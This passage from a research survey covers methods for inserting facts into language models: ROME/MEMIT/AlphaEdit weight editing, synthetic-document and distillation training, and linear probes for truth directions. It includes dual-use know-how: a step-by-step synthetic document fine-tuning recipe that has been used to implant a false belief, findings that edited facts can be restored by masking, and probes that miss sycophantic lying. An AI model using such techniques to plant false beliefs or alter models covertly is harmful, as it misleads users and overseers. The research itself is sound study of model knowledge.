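Meng and colleagues took these results as support for their view that the middle MLP layers store facts. When they tried the edit at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, close to the layers they had identified by causal tracing.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, objected that a successful edit does not show that the chosen place is necessary or the best one, or that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger. They found that causal tracing gave little indication of which MLP layer was best to edit. This is consistent with the pattern Meng and colleagues saw, because a pattern can hold on average over many facts and still be a poor guide to any particular one.

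Editing one layer can change the model's answer even if the fact is stored in other layers. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough vector from one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

### Editing thousands of facts together

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool for one fact at a time. For large sets they developed MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It replaces the strict condition with a compromise, minimising the combined error on old and new pairs. For a matrix K₁ of new keys, the change is

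Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of R is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. C₀ plays the role of C and includes a weight that sets how strongly to protect old pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as requiring the new pair to hold exactly, and MEMIT as fitting it by least squares, which can leave a small error.

MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change very much. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8, then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one. After recomputing the activations, it changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference, and continues in this way until layer 8 supplies the rest.

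In one test, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 true, real-world facts into GPT-J in a single operation. The share of these facts that the model answered correctly rose from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent, and it answered 89.7 per cent correctly when the questions were paraphrased. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that editing can write a large batch of checked statements into a model's weights, but the test covered only direct questions asked straight after the edit.

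### Keeping edits away from preserved facts

MEMIT trades off storing new facts against preserving old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid this trade-off by changing the weights only in directions that the preserved facts do not use.

The team collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and calculates the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the preserved keys use it. Let U contain only the directions with an eigenvalue of practically zero. The matrix P = UUᵀ then removes everything else from a vector. Multiplying any change Δ by P gives

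(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

because PK₀ is zero. The preserved keys keep their values however large Δ is. A further term in the calculation protects facts from earlier rounds of editing.

If keys had two dimensions and all the preserved keys lay along (1, 0), P would delete the first number of every key and keep the second. An edit could still change the value for the key (0.6, 0.8), because its second number is not zero, but it could not change the value for (1, 0). The protection therefore also limits which facts an edit can correct.

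Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the facts that the sampled keys represent. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit's efficacy in Llama 3 (8 billion weights) was 98.9 per cent, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT. Its neighbourhood score was 67.9 per cent, above MEMIT's 51.6 but below the unedited model's 89.5.

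### The consequences of an edited fact

If a company moves its headquarters from Oslo to Rome, it is now based in Italy, and its phones come from an Italian-based firm. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such further changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. It has six kinds of test:

- **Logical generalisation:** if an edit makes Anna the sister of Ben, Ben should also become Anna's sibling.
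- **Composition, in two forms:** the model combines the new fact with another one, either about the new answer (Rome is in Italy) or about something that leads to the subject (the company makes a certain phone).
- **Subject aliasing:** the edit should apply when a question uses another name for the company.
- **Preservation:** where several answers are right, adding one should not remove the others.
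- **Relation specificity:** the company's founder should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to make the further changes. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on the two composition tests, and performance falls as questions require more steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalisation as the hardest category.

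These failures are unsurprising given how ROME is derived. It chooses v\* to produce one answer to one kind of question, and nothing in the formula changes "Norway" if the model stores the company's country as a separate property. Protecting other facts more strongly can't solve this, because it would also preserve the ones that ought to change.

If a verified fact corrects one isolated error in a model, the related facts the model has stored may already agree with the correction. But if the world has changed, as when a company moves its headquarters, those related facts are out of date too, and each may need its own edit.

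### Long sequences of edits

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time. The neighbourhood score declined continuously, although MEMIT forgot almost three times fewer earlier edits than ROME.

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), Thede, Roth and colleagues ran a much larger test with real facts. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-and-answer pairs in eight batches, built from the additions and changes between successive versions of Wikidata from February to July 2024. The five models they tested, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, initially got an average of 82 per cent of the questions wrong. The benchmark also includes rewordings of the questions, related facts that should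 stay the same, and questions that combine two updates. For example, podcasts take their name from the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, so a model could be asked who makes the product that podcasts are named after.

In Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE, which is designed for long sequences of updates and keeps edited copies of weights beside the originals, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

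Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better for about the first 100,000 updates, then also declined. It remained effective over the whole sequence when the team blended the newly trained LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each batch. The most accurate approach left the model's weights unchanged and used a search system to find stored question-and-answer pairs and put them in the prompt, which at most doubled the time per answer. It was nearly perfect on the original questions and 78.6 per cent accurate on rewordings, but barely helped with questions that combined two updates. The search found both necessary facts in only 10 per cent of those cases.

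Developers of newer editing methods can reply that ROME and MEMIT lack adequate constraints. Fang and colleagues found that Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks held steady through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while other methods had ruined the model by 2,000. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to three existing methods improved their general ability by 42.65 per cent on average. Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so their results do not refute this argument.

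A later paper, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives GPT-J's CounterFact scores as reported by this study and by each method's developers.

| Method | Edits | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | Meng and colleagues |
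| ROME | 1 at a time, on separate copies | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME | 10,000 in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 in sequence | 48.3 | 48.9 | 51.4 | Suresh and Hariharan |
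| AlphaEdit | 10,000 in sequence | 97.8 | 89.7 | 62.2 | Suresh and Hariharan |

Each test compares two answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. All four models in the longer test fell to about that level at 5,000 edits. By 10,000, GPT-J had almost fully recovered and Llama 3 had partly recovered, but GPT-2 XL and a smaller Llama model had not. It is hard to see why another 5,000 edits would repair a damaged model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or comes from a fault in the evaluation.

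The loss of general ability is easier to interpret. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3's score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from over 0.8 to under 0.1. AlphaEdit also worked well in one Qwen model but failed in Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may break AlphaEdit's calculation. The Phi-3 result is weaker evidence, because that model hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones even before editing.

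The edited models also produced incoherent text while their efficacy scores remained high. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether editing or a fault in the published code had caused this. Constraints seem to delay the damage from repeated edits, but they did not prevent it in these tests. Avoiding interference also does not make an edited fact behave like ordinary knowledge, since AlphaEdit did poorly when Slocum and colleagues tested belief depth.

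### Was the old fact overwritten or suppressed?

After a successful edit the model gives the new answer, but the old one may still be in its weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for it by training a mask, which sets some weights in the edited matrix to zero and keeps the rest. Training favoured masks that restored the old answers, removed few weights and otherwise kept the model close to its original behaviour. They trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on 1,000 facts edited together and tested it on another 1,000.

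Across three models, the masks removed 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited layer and reversed 68 to 82 per cent of the unseen edits, making the old answer more probable than the new one again. By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model in 60 to 78 per cent of cases. The masks for MEMIT edits removed less than 9 per cent of the weights, while those for ROME edits removed at least 10 per cent. The ROME mask also reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL, and 59 per cent in Llama 3.2, for kinds of relation it had not been trained on.

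The mask can only delete weights and was trained on other facts, so it cannot have supplied the old answers, which must have survived the edit. This is good evidence against complete erasure, and it fits the derivation. ROME overwrites the old value for one key in one layer, since Ŵk\* equals v\*, but it leaves the other layers untouched, and they can still contribute to the old answer. The edit can therefore overwrite the fact in that layer while only suppressing it in the model as a whole.

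Holmov and colleagues also propose how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score about 35 times as large, and attention in later layers then added far more to the new answer. The mask removed this surge. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so most edits depended on the masked weights. They conclude that edits work by making later layers attend too much to the edited signal. But they measured how much attention layers add to the answer, which could also rise if attention copied an unusually strong signal in the normal way.

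Nobody has yet run this test on AlphaEdit. For ROME and MEMIT, the result means that correcting a popular error can leave the error in the weights, and later changes to a small part of one layer may bring it back. If the model had no earlier answer, as with an obscure truth, there is nothing to suppress, but the new fact could still be fragile because it may be stored in only one layer or a few.

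## Training facts in by repetition, varied documents and distillation

The alternative to editing weights directly is to train the model on text that contains the fact, so that the training algorithm determines which weights change. The result depends heavily on the text used.

### Why a model can recite a sentence it cannot use

Next-token training on a sentence with tokens s₁ to s_T minimises

L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

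Suppose the sentence is the invented fact "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". Only the last part of the sum concerns the fact, and it rewards the model for producing "Copperton" after exactly the words "The capital city of Andoria is". It does not reward a correct answer to "Which city is Andoria governed from?", or to any question that begins with Copperton. The loss reaches its minimum once the model can finish the sentence, however it does so.

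Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) measured how wide this gap can be in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They wrote one six-sentence biography for each of 10,000 invented people, with the details always in the same order, and trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on them. The model then correctly completed 98.7 per cent of the biographical statements but correctly answered only 0.2 per cent of questions about the same details.

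Some of this failure came from the unfamiliar question format, so the team trained the model further on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose to only 35.9 per cent, although the model could still complete 97.2 per cent of the statements. It correctly answered 78.9 per cent of questions about birth dates, which came first in each biography, but only 16.4 per cent of those about employers, which came fifth. During training the model had always produced the employer after four other sentences about the person, whereas a question supplied little more than the name.

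Mixing the biographies and the questions in a single round of training raised overall accuracy to 74.7 per cent. In an earlier, similar experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li found an even larger difference, with accuracy of 9.7 per cent after two separate stages and 88.6 per cent after mixed training. Someone adding checked facts to a model should therefore include questions about some of them from the start.

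### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact but recall it only in the order it was trained on, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues called the reversal curse in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their main test, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random. One set of training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another set, about different people, put the description first. When a prompt reversed the order, the model gave the correct completion no higher probability than a random one.

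This follows from the training objective, because a model can learn to produce the film after the name without learning to produce the name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing Llama, which predicts text from left to right, with GLM, which also learns to fill in gaps. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

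Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, proposed training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They also argue that more web text won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and many may never appear in both orders. These are early results on old models, but writing each fact in both directions takes little work for a small set of checked facts.

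### Restating a fact and associating its parts

Allen-Zhu and Li also found in 2023 that a model can answer questions about a fact much more reliably if it was trained on that fact in varied wordings. Repeating one wording mainly strengthens the link between that wording and its ending. When the wording varies, the model gains more by learning the fact that the sentences share.

Restating a fact may still not be enough for a model to reason with it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One version of the training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings, while the other only referred to it indirectly. For example, an indirect passage might say that Northbridge is red and Copperton is green, and then that the capital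 of Andoria is green. Each indirect passage mentioned several cities, so the model could not find the right one by learning only which names occur together.

Both versions taught an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to answer every direct question, but the results differed on other tasks:

| Task | Direct statements (%) | Indirect references (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
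| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Commonsense reasoning with the fact | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Combining two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 |

After training on the direct statements, the model gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". It had learned that the words appear together, which the researchers call co-occurrence, but not how they are related. Using a larger model did not help, as one with 70 billion weights trained on the direct statements combined two facts correctly in only 35 per cent of cases.

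The two kinds of learning also changed different weights. When the researchers undid the training layer by layer, answers based on co-occurrence depended mostly on the middle layers, and the more usable knowledge depended on the lowest third. The test was very small, with twenty pairs of facts built from templates, but the result suggests that a corpus should include texts that require the fact as well as texts that state it.

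### Building a varied corpus

Writing thousands of such texts by hand for every fact is impractical, so researchers have another language model write them. EntiGraph, one of the best-known methods, first has the model list the entities in a source document, such as people, places and concepts. It then prompts the model to discuss how particular pairs and triples of these entities are related in the context of the document. The number of possible prompts grows quickly with the number of entities, and a document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes the aim as diversifying and expanding a small body of text so that a model can learn from it efficiently.

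Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, asked whether such elaborate steps are necessary. Their method repeatedly applies seven fixed prompts to the source to generate key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. Each prompt also includes an instruction to keep strictly to the source. The target model then trains on all the generated text.

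One test trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on text that the model itself had written from 200 Wikipedia passages. Before training, it answered 31.3 per cent of questions about the passages correctly. After training on 120 million tokens of the new text, about 4,000 times the length of the passages, it answered 91.3 per cent correctly without the passages in its prompt. The original model scored 91.4 per cent with the passages in its prompt. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model ordinary, mostly true information well enough for it to answer direct questions.

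The choice of prompts seems to matter less than the amount of text. Plain rephrasing on the same scale reached 86.9 per cent. On questions about much longer documents, SPA scored 57.0 per cent and EntiGraph 56.2, up from 39.3 before training. SPA's text came from a model that costs about a fiftieth as much to use as EntiGraph's. Variety still matters. SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the text-writing model, was ahead when there was little text but levelled off at 74.2 per cent on the Wikipedia questions. Tang and colleagues found that its output had become very repetitive.

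EntiGraph and SPA need a substantial source document, because a single distilled fact has few entities to connect. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) starts from one claim and builds a setting around it. Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant their false law of gravity. The following steps would apply SDF to the fact that most cakes bake at about 350°F.

1. Someone writes a background description of a world in which the fact holds, including its consequences. Recipes give this temperature, for instance, and ovens have a preset for it.
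2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as recipes, oven manuals and cookery-course notes.
3. For each type, it proposes specific ideas, such as a manual page that explains how to adjust the preset for a fan oven.
4. It writes each document so that the fact appears as something taken for granted.
5. It then revises the documents to make them more realistic and to remove anything that conflicts with the description.
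6. The target model trains on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, by plain next-token prediction.

The documents thus both state the fact directly and use it, and the web text keeps the model from being trained only on text about cakes. Tests of belief depth have relied heavily on this method. Its weakness for verified facts is that a long document contains many claims besides the verified one, and training teaches those too.

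### Varying the input instead of the text

Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, try to get the benefit of variety without writing any new text. Each time the model sees a training passage, their method replaces a random selection of input tokens, either with a mask token or with random ones, but leaves the tokens that the model has to predict unchanged. If s̃ is the corrupted passage, the loss is

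L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s̃₁ … s̃ₜ₋₁)

If a sentence describes Michael Chen as the product development lead at a company, the input might lose "Chen" and "development" in one round and "lead" in the next. The model must still predict the original words, so it cannot depend on one exact sequence. Corrupting 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens worked best, while corrupting half removed too much information.

The main test used documents about 24 invented companies and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. The model scored 26.84 per cent on questions about the companies after training with masking on the original documents alone, and 22.35 per cent after standard training on nine times as much rephrased data. Another comparison in the paper gives closer figures, 27.6 per cent for masking and 27.4 per cent for standard training with tenfold rephrasing. It is therefore safer to conclude that masking can match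 a good deal of rephrasing than that it works better.

These scores are also low, with nearly three-quarters of the answers still wrong. The gains were much smaller in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, whose average score across four sets of documents rose from 17.8 to 19.9 per cent. Corruption worked best when combined with new text. A model trained on tenfold EntiGraph data scored 36.1 per cent without masking and 53.1 per cent with it.

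### Memorising first and generalising afterwards

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, take nearly the opposite approach. They first use many repetitions to make the model memorise pairs of names joined by an initially meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tune it on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", which teaches the model what [X] means.

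In a test with invented facts about authors, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model memorised 100 pairs in 20 passes. One further pass over 50 of them, using a single question wording, raised accuracy on new wordings to 98 per cent. Using only one pair and one wording gave 76 per cent. With three memorisation passes instead of 20, the 98 per cent figure fell to 35 per cent. Across five relations, the method reached about 90 per cent accuracy with roughly half the training tokens that standard fine-tuning needed.

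This suggests that rote learning does not always prevent generalisation. Repetition seems to do more harm when it ties a fact to a particular sentence than when it teaches the link without any particular wording. The method only partly overcame the reversal curse, raising accuracy on reversed questions about mothers from 0 to 26 per cent. The team did not test what else the model forgot.

It also showed that even when a model has learned to link the right two names, later training can easily change what that link means. After fine-tuning on malicious questions, a model reused pairs it had learned as mother and child to answer questions about who was abusing whom.

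### Context distillation in numbers

All of these methods train on fixed target words. In context distillation the target is instead the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Written out token by token for a fact c, a question q and an answer with tokens a₁ to a_N, the objective is to minimise

L = (1/N) Σᵢ KL( p_teacher(· | c, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two sets of probabilities P and Q:

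KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that only two answers to a question about Andoria's capital are possible, Copperton and Northbridge. The teacher has read that it is Copperton and gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student has not, and gives each 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

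The divergence falls to about 0.037 if training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, reaches zero at 0.9 and 0.1, and rises again to about 0.144 at 0.99 and 0.01. Plain fine-tuning on the answer "Copperton" instead keeps pushing that answer's probability, p, towards 1, because the loss, −ln p, keeps falling, from 0.105 when p is 0.9 to 0.010 when p is 0.99.

The same formula limits side effects. Where the fact makes no difference to the next token, teacher and student start with the same predictions, so the loss does not push the student to change. But the student also learns the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher is given a correction to a popular error and still assigns the truth a probability of only 0.6, distillation trains the student towards 0.6.

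### Who writes the training text

Distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities on some text, which the teacher need not have written. If a model that sees the fact writes the answers, the text covers the fact well, but the student practises only on well-informed answers, while in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. If the student writes the answers without seeing the fact, the teacher can supply better probabilities where the student goes wrong. This takes more computing because the student has to write new text as it learns.

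Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, showed early on that context distillation can teach a model facts. For each new entity, they had a model write five short continuations of a one-sentence definition. They then trained the student to match a teacher that had the definition in its prompt, on the tokens after the entity's name. One test defined *Dracula* as a horror series and asked the model to complete "Dracula makes me", with "scared" among the options. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on such questions rose from 32.9 to 65.3 per cent when GPT-3.5 wrote the continuations, and to 58.2 per cent when GPT-2 XL wrote them itself. With the definition in the prompt instead, it scored 64.1 per cent.

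A harder test measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, on real Wikipedia sentences about entities that first appeared in 2022. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, distillation lowered perplexity from 8.6 to 7.8, while fine-tuning on the definition raised it to 9.0. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered it from 8.6 to 7.2, so distillation achieved a little over half of that reduction.

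The improvement came mainly from the definition rather than from extra knowledge in GPT-3.5's text. In GPT-Neo, a model of similar size to GPT-2 XL, continuations written for other entities still gave about three-quarters of the benefit once the team put the right name in front of them. Training with the right continuations but the wrong definition made the model worse than it was before training.

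Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried false statements from the CounterFact set. Distillation badly damaged the model's answers about similar subjects, though in the Wikipedia test it had not badly damaged answers about unrelated entities. They suggest that blatantly false statements may disturb a model more than correct statements about new things. Because the two tests measure damage differently, this is only a hint that true facts have an advantage, but it is one of the few in this literature. The experiments covered at most 150 entities at once and models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

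*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to whole documents. A model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, without seeing the test questions, and answered them with the document in view. It then taught a copy of itself fitted with a large LoRA adapter. To give the student practice with mistakes, the team added randomness when generating the answers, so that some contained errors. The student could then learn from the teacher's probabilities how to continue sensibly after an error.

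Distillation raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 38.2 to 93.6 per cent on questions about some 190 New York Times articles. Fine-tuning on answers to the same questions reached 87.5 per cent, and a search system that put relevant documents in the prompt reached 96.3. The team also tested questions that combine two paragraphs, after training only on questions about single paragraphs. On these, distillation raised accuracy from 53.0 to 73.7 per cent, compared with 68.9 for fine-tuning and 79.5 for search. Distillation and search together did best, at 82.1.

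Text from a much larger model slightly lowered most of the 8-billion-weight model's scores. Kujanpää and colleagues think part of the student's training then goes into copying an unfamiliar style. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model did benefit from a larger model's text, probably because its own training text was poor. The random answers improved the results of distillation, but when the team used them as fixed targets for fine-tuning, accuracy on Reddit posts fell from 69.8 to 64.1 per cent. This matters for checked facts because errors in machine-written text do less harm when a teacher with the right document supplies the targets.

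The method also lowered the student's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent, although fine-tuning lowered it more, to 31.9. When the method's training included general instructions on which the student had to keep its original probabilities, the score recovered to 37.2. Another language model graded the answers, and a manual check suggested that about 2 per cent of its grades were clearly wrong.

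### Mixing informed and uninformed tokens

*MIXSD* (2026) attributes much of this kind of forgetting to training text that the model would hardly ever write itself. Its method, MixSD, builds each training answer one token at a time. With probability 1 − λ the next token comes from the model with the fact in its prompt, and with probability λ from the same model without it. The model then trains on the finished answer by ordinary next-token prediction. At λ = 0.3, only 4 to 8 per cent of the tokens in these answers had a probability below about 0.03 per cent under the original model, compared with 27 to 42 per cent in the standard answers.

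The researchers tested recall of invented facts, and used the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge to measure lost ability. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and a teacher that sees the fact supplies the target probabilities.

| Training method | Recall of the facts (%) | Other abilities (%) |
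|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 100 | 46.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 99 | 61.8 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 99 | 70.0 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 | 72.4 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 73 | 70.8 |

A model with 1.7 billion weights lost much more of its performance on other tests. At λ = 0.3 it recalled every fact, but its average on those tests fell from 56.5 to 39.9 per cent. Standard fine-tuning reduced that average to 14.3 per cent.

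The recall scores come from the questions the model was trained on, so they do not show that it could answer new ones. A separate experiment tested new cases, using invented arithmetic operations instead of facts. The 8-billion-weight model applied these operations correctly to new numbers in 89.1 per cent of cases at λ = 0.3, compared with 86.9 per cent after standard fine-tuning.

Mixing could be a problem when the truth contradicts a popular error. Suppose the informed model gives the truth a probability of 0.9 and the uninformed model gives it 0.1. If each answer is a single token, the share of training answers that are true is 0.9(1 − λ) + 0.1λ. That is 66 per cent at λ = 0.3, 50 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 34 per cent at λ = 0.7, where most of the training answers are wrong. In practice, mixing at λ = 0.3 was about as accurate as fine-tuning at replacing facts that the models had already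 learned.

### Data, use and cost compared

No experiment has run all of these methods on the same facts. Pulivarthi and colleagues come closest for those that only change the training text. They estimated the computing needed to write the text and train on it, in units of 10¹⁵ operations, for the invented companies:

| Training text | Accuracy (%) | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 13.6 | 20 |
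| Original documents with masking | 27.6 | 30 |
| Tenfold rephrasing | 27.4 | 198 |
| Tenfold EntiGraph | 36.1 | 295 |
| Tenfold EntiGraph with masking | 53.1 | 295 |

One pass over SPA's 120 million tokens for 200 short passages would take about 5,000 of these units with a 7-billion-weight model, by their way of counting. The computation needed for the very high accuracy on Wikipedia questions may therefore be acceptable for a few hundred documents, but it quickly becomes large for millions of facts.

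Kujanpää and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning needs about ten times as many training questions to match distillation that uses 20 training questions per test question. Each distillation step takes longer because the teacher model also has to process the text, but distillation still reached a given accuracy sooner. Training the 8-billion-weight model took about a day on one graphics processor. MixSD adds only the one-time work of generating the mixed answers, whereas in on-policy distillation the student model generated eight answers to every question. Rote memorisation needs the least text, but it was tested only on facts that can be expressed as a pair of names.

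The methods differ most clearly on questions that need more than recall. Indirect references, SPA and document distillation all have good results on combining facts, while tests of masking and MixSD mainly show that a model can answer direct questions or keep its other abilities. For a modest set of checked facts, the evidence favours training on varied texts that use each fact in both directions, with some questions mixed in. Distillation is worth adding where the model already treats the fact as true when it is given in the prompt.

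## How truth and falsehood show up in activations

A model can store a fact and still give a wrong answer, so its answers are incomplete evidence of what it has learned. Researchers therefore also examine the activations it computes while processing a statement. True and false statements often produce measurably different activations, but researchers disagree about what the difference represents.

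### What a linear probe computes

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A researcher labels a set of statements as true or false, runs the model on each one and records the residual stream at the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence. If h is this vector and μ is the average over all the statements, the probe calculates

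p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only the vector w, which is the truth direction, and does not change the model's own weights.

Suppose the activations have only two entries and training gives w = (2, −1). If h − μ is (1.5, 1) for "Paris is in France", the dot product is 3 − 1 = 2 and the probability is about 0.88. If h − μ is (−1, 0.5) for "Paris is in Japan", the dot product is −2.5 and the probability is about 0.08.

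A common score for probes is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

### How researchers found truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. Exactly one of them is true, so their probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ should add up to 1. The method looks for a direction that minimises the average of

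(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Features other than truth can also satisfy both terms. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the search may find some other prominent difference between the two statements.

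In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements about topics such as cities and animals, and it separated the true statements from the false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such classifiers failed on the same statements with "not" added, which suggested that they had learned something other than truth.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied activations for very simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They found a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about what Spanish words mean, although the two topics have little in common except that their statements can be true or false.

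They also tested whether the model uses the direction by adding it to the activations at the end of a false statement and having the model label the statement TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does real truths. In the 70-billion-weight model, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.81, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.95 for the reverse effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of a statement, at least for simple sentences.

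### Topics, negation and larger models

Later work confirms that truth directions carry over between many topics, but with clear exceptions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model on definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on sycophantic lying too, so a shared direction exists, but training a probe on plain facts alone does not find it.

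The problem with negation depends partly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on these sentences from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated sentences. The early layers may represent only that Paris and France belong together, which makes the plain sentence true but the negated one false.

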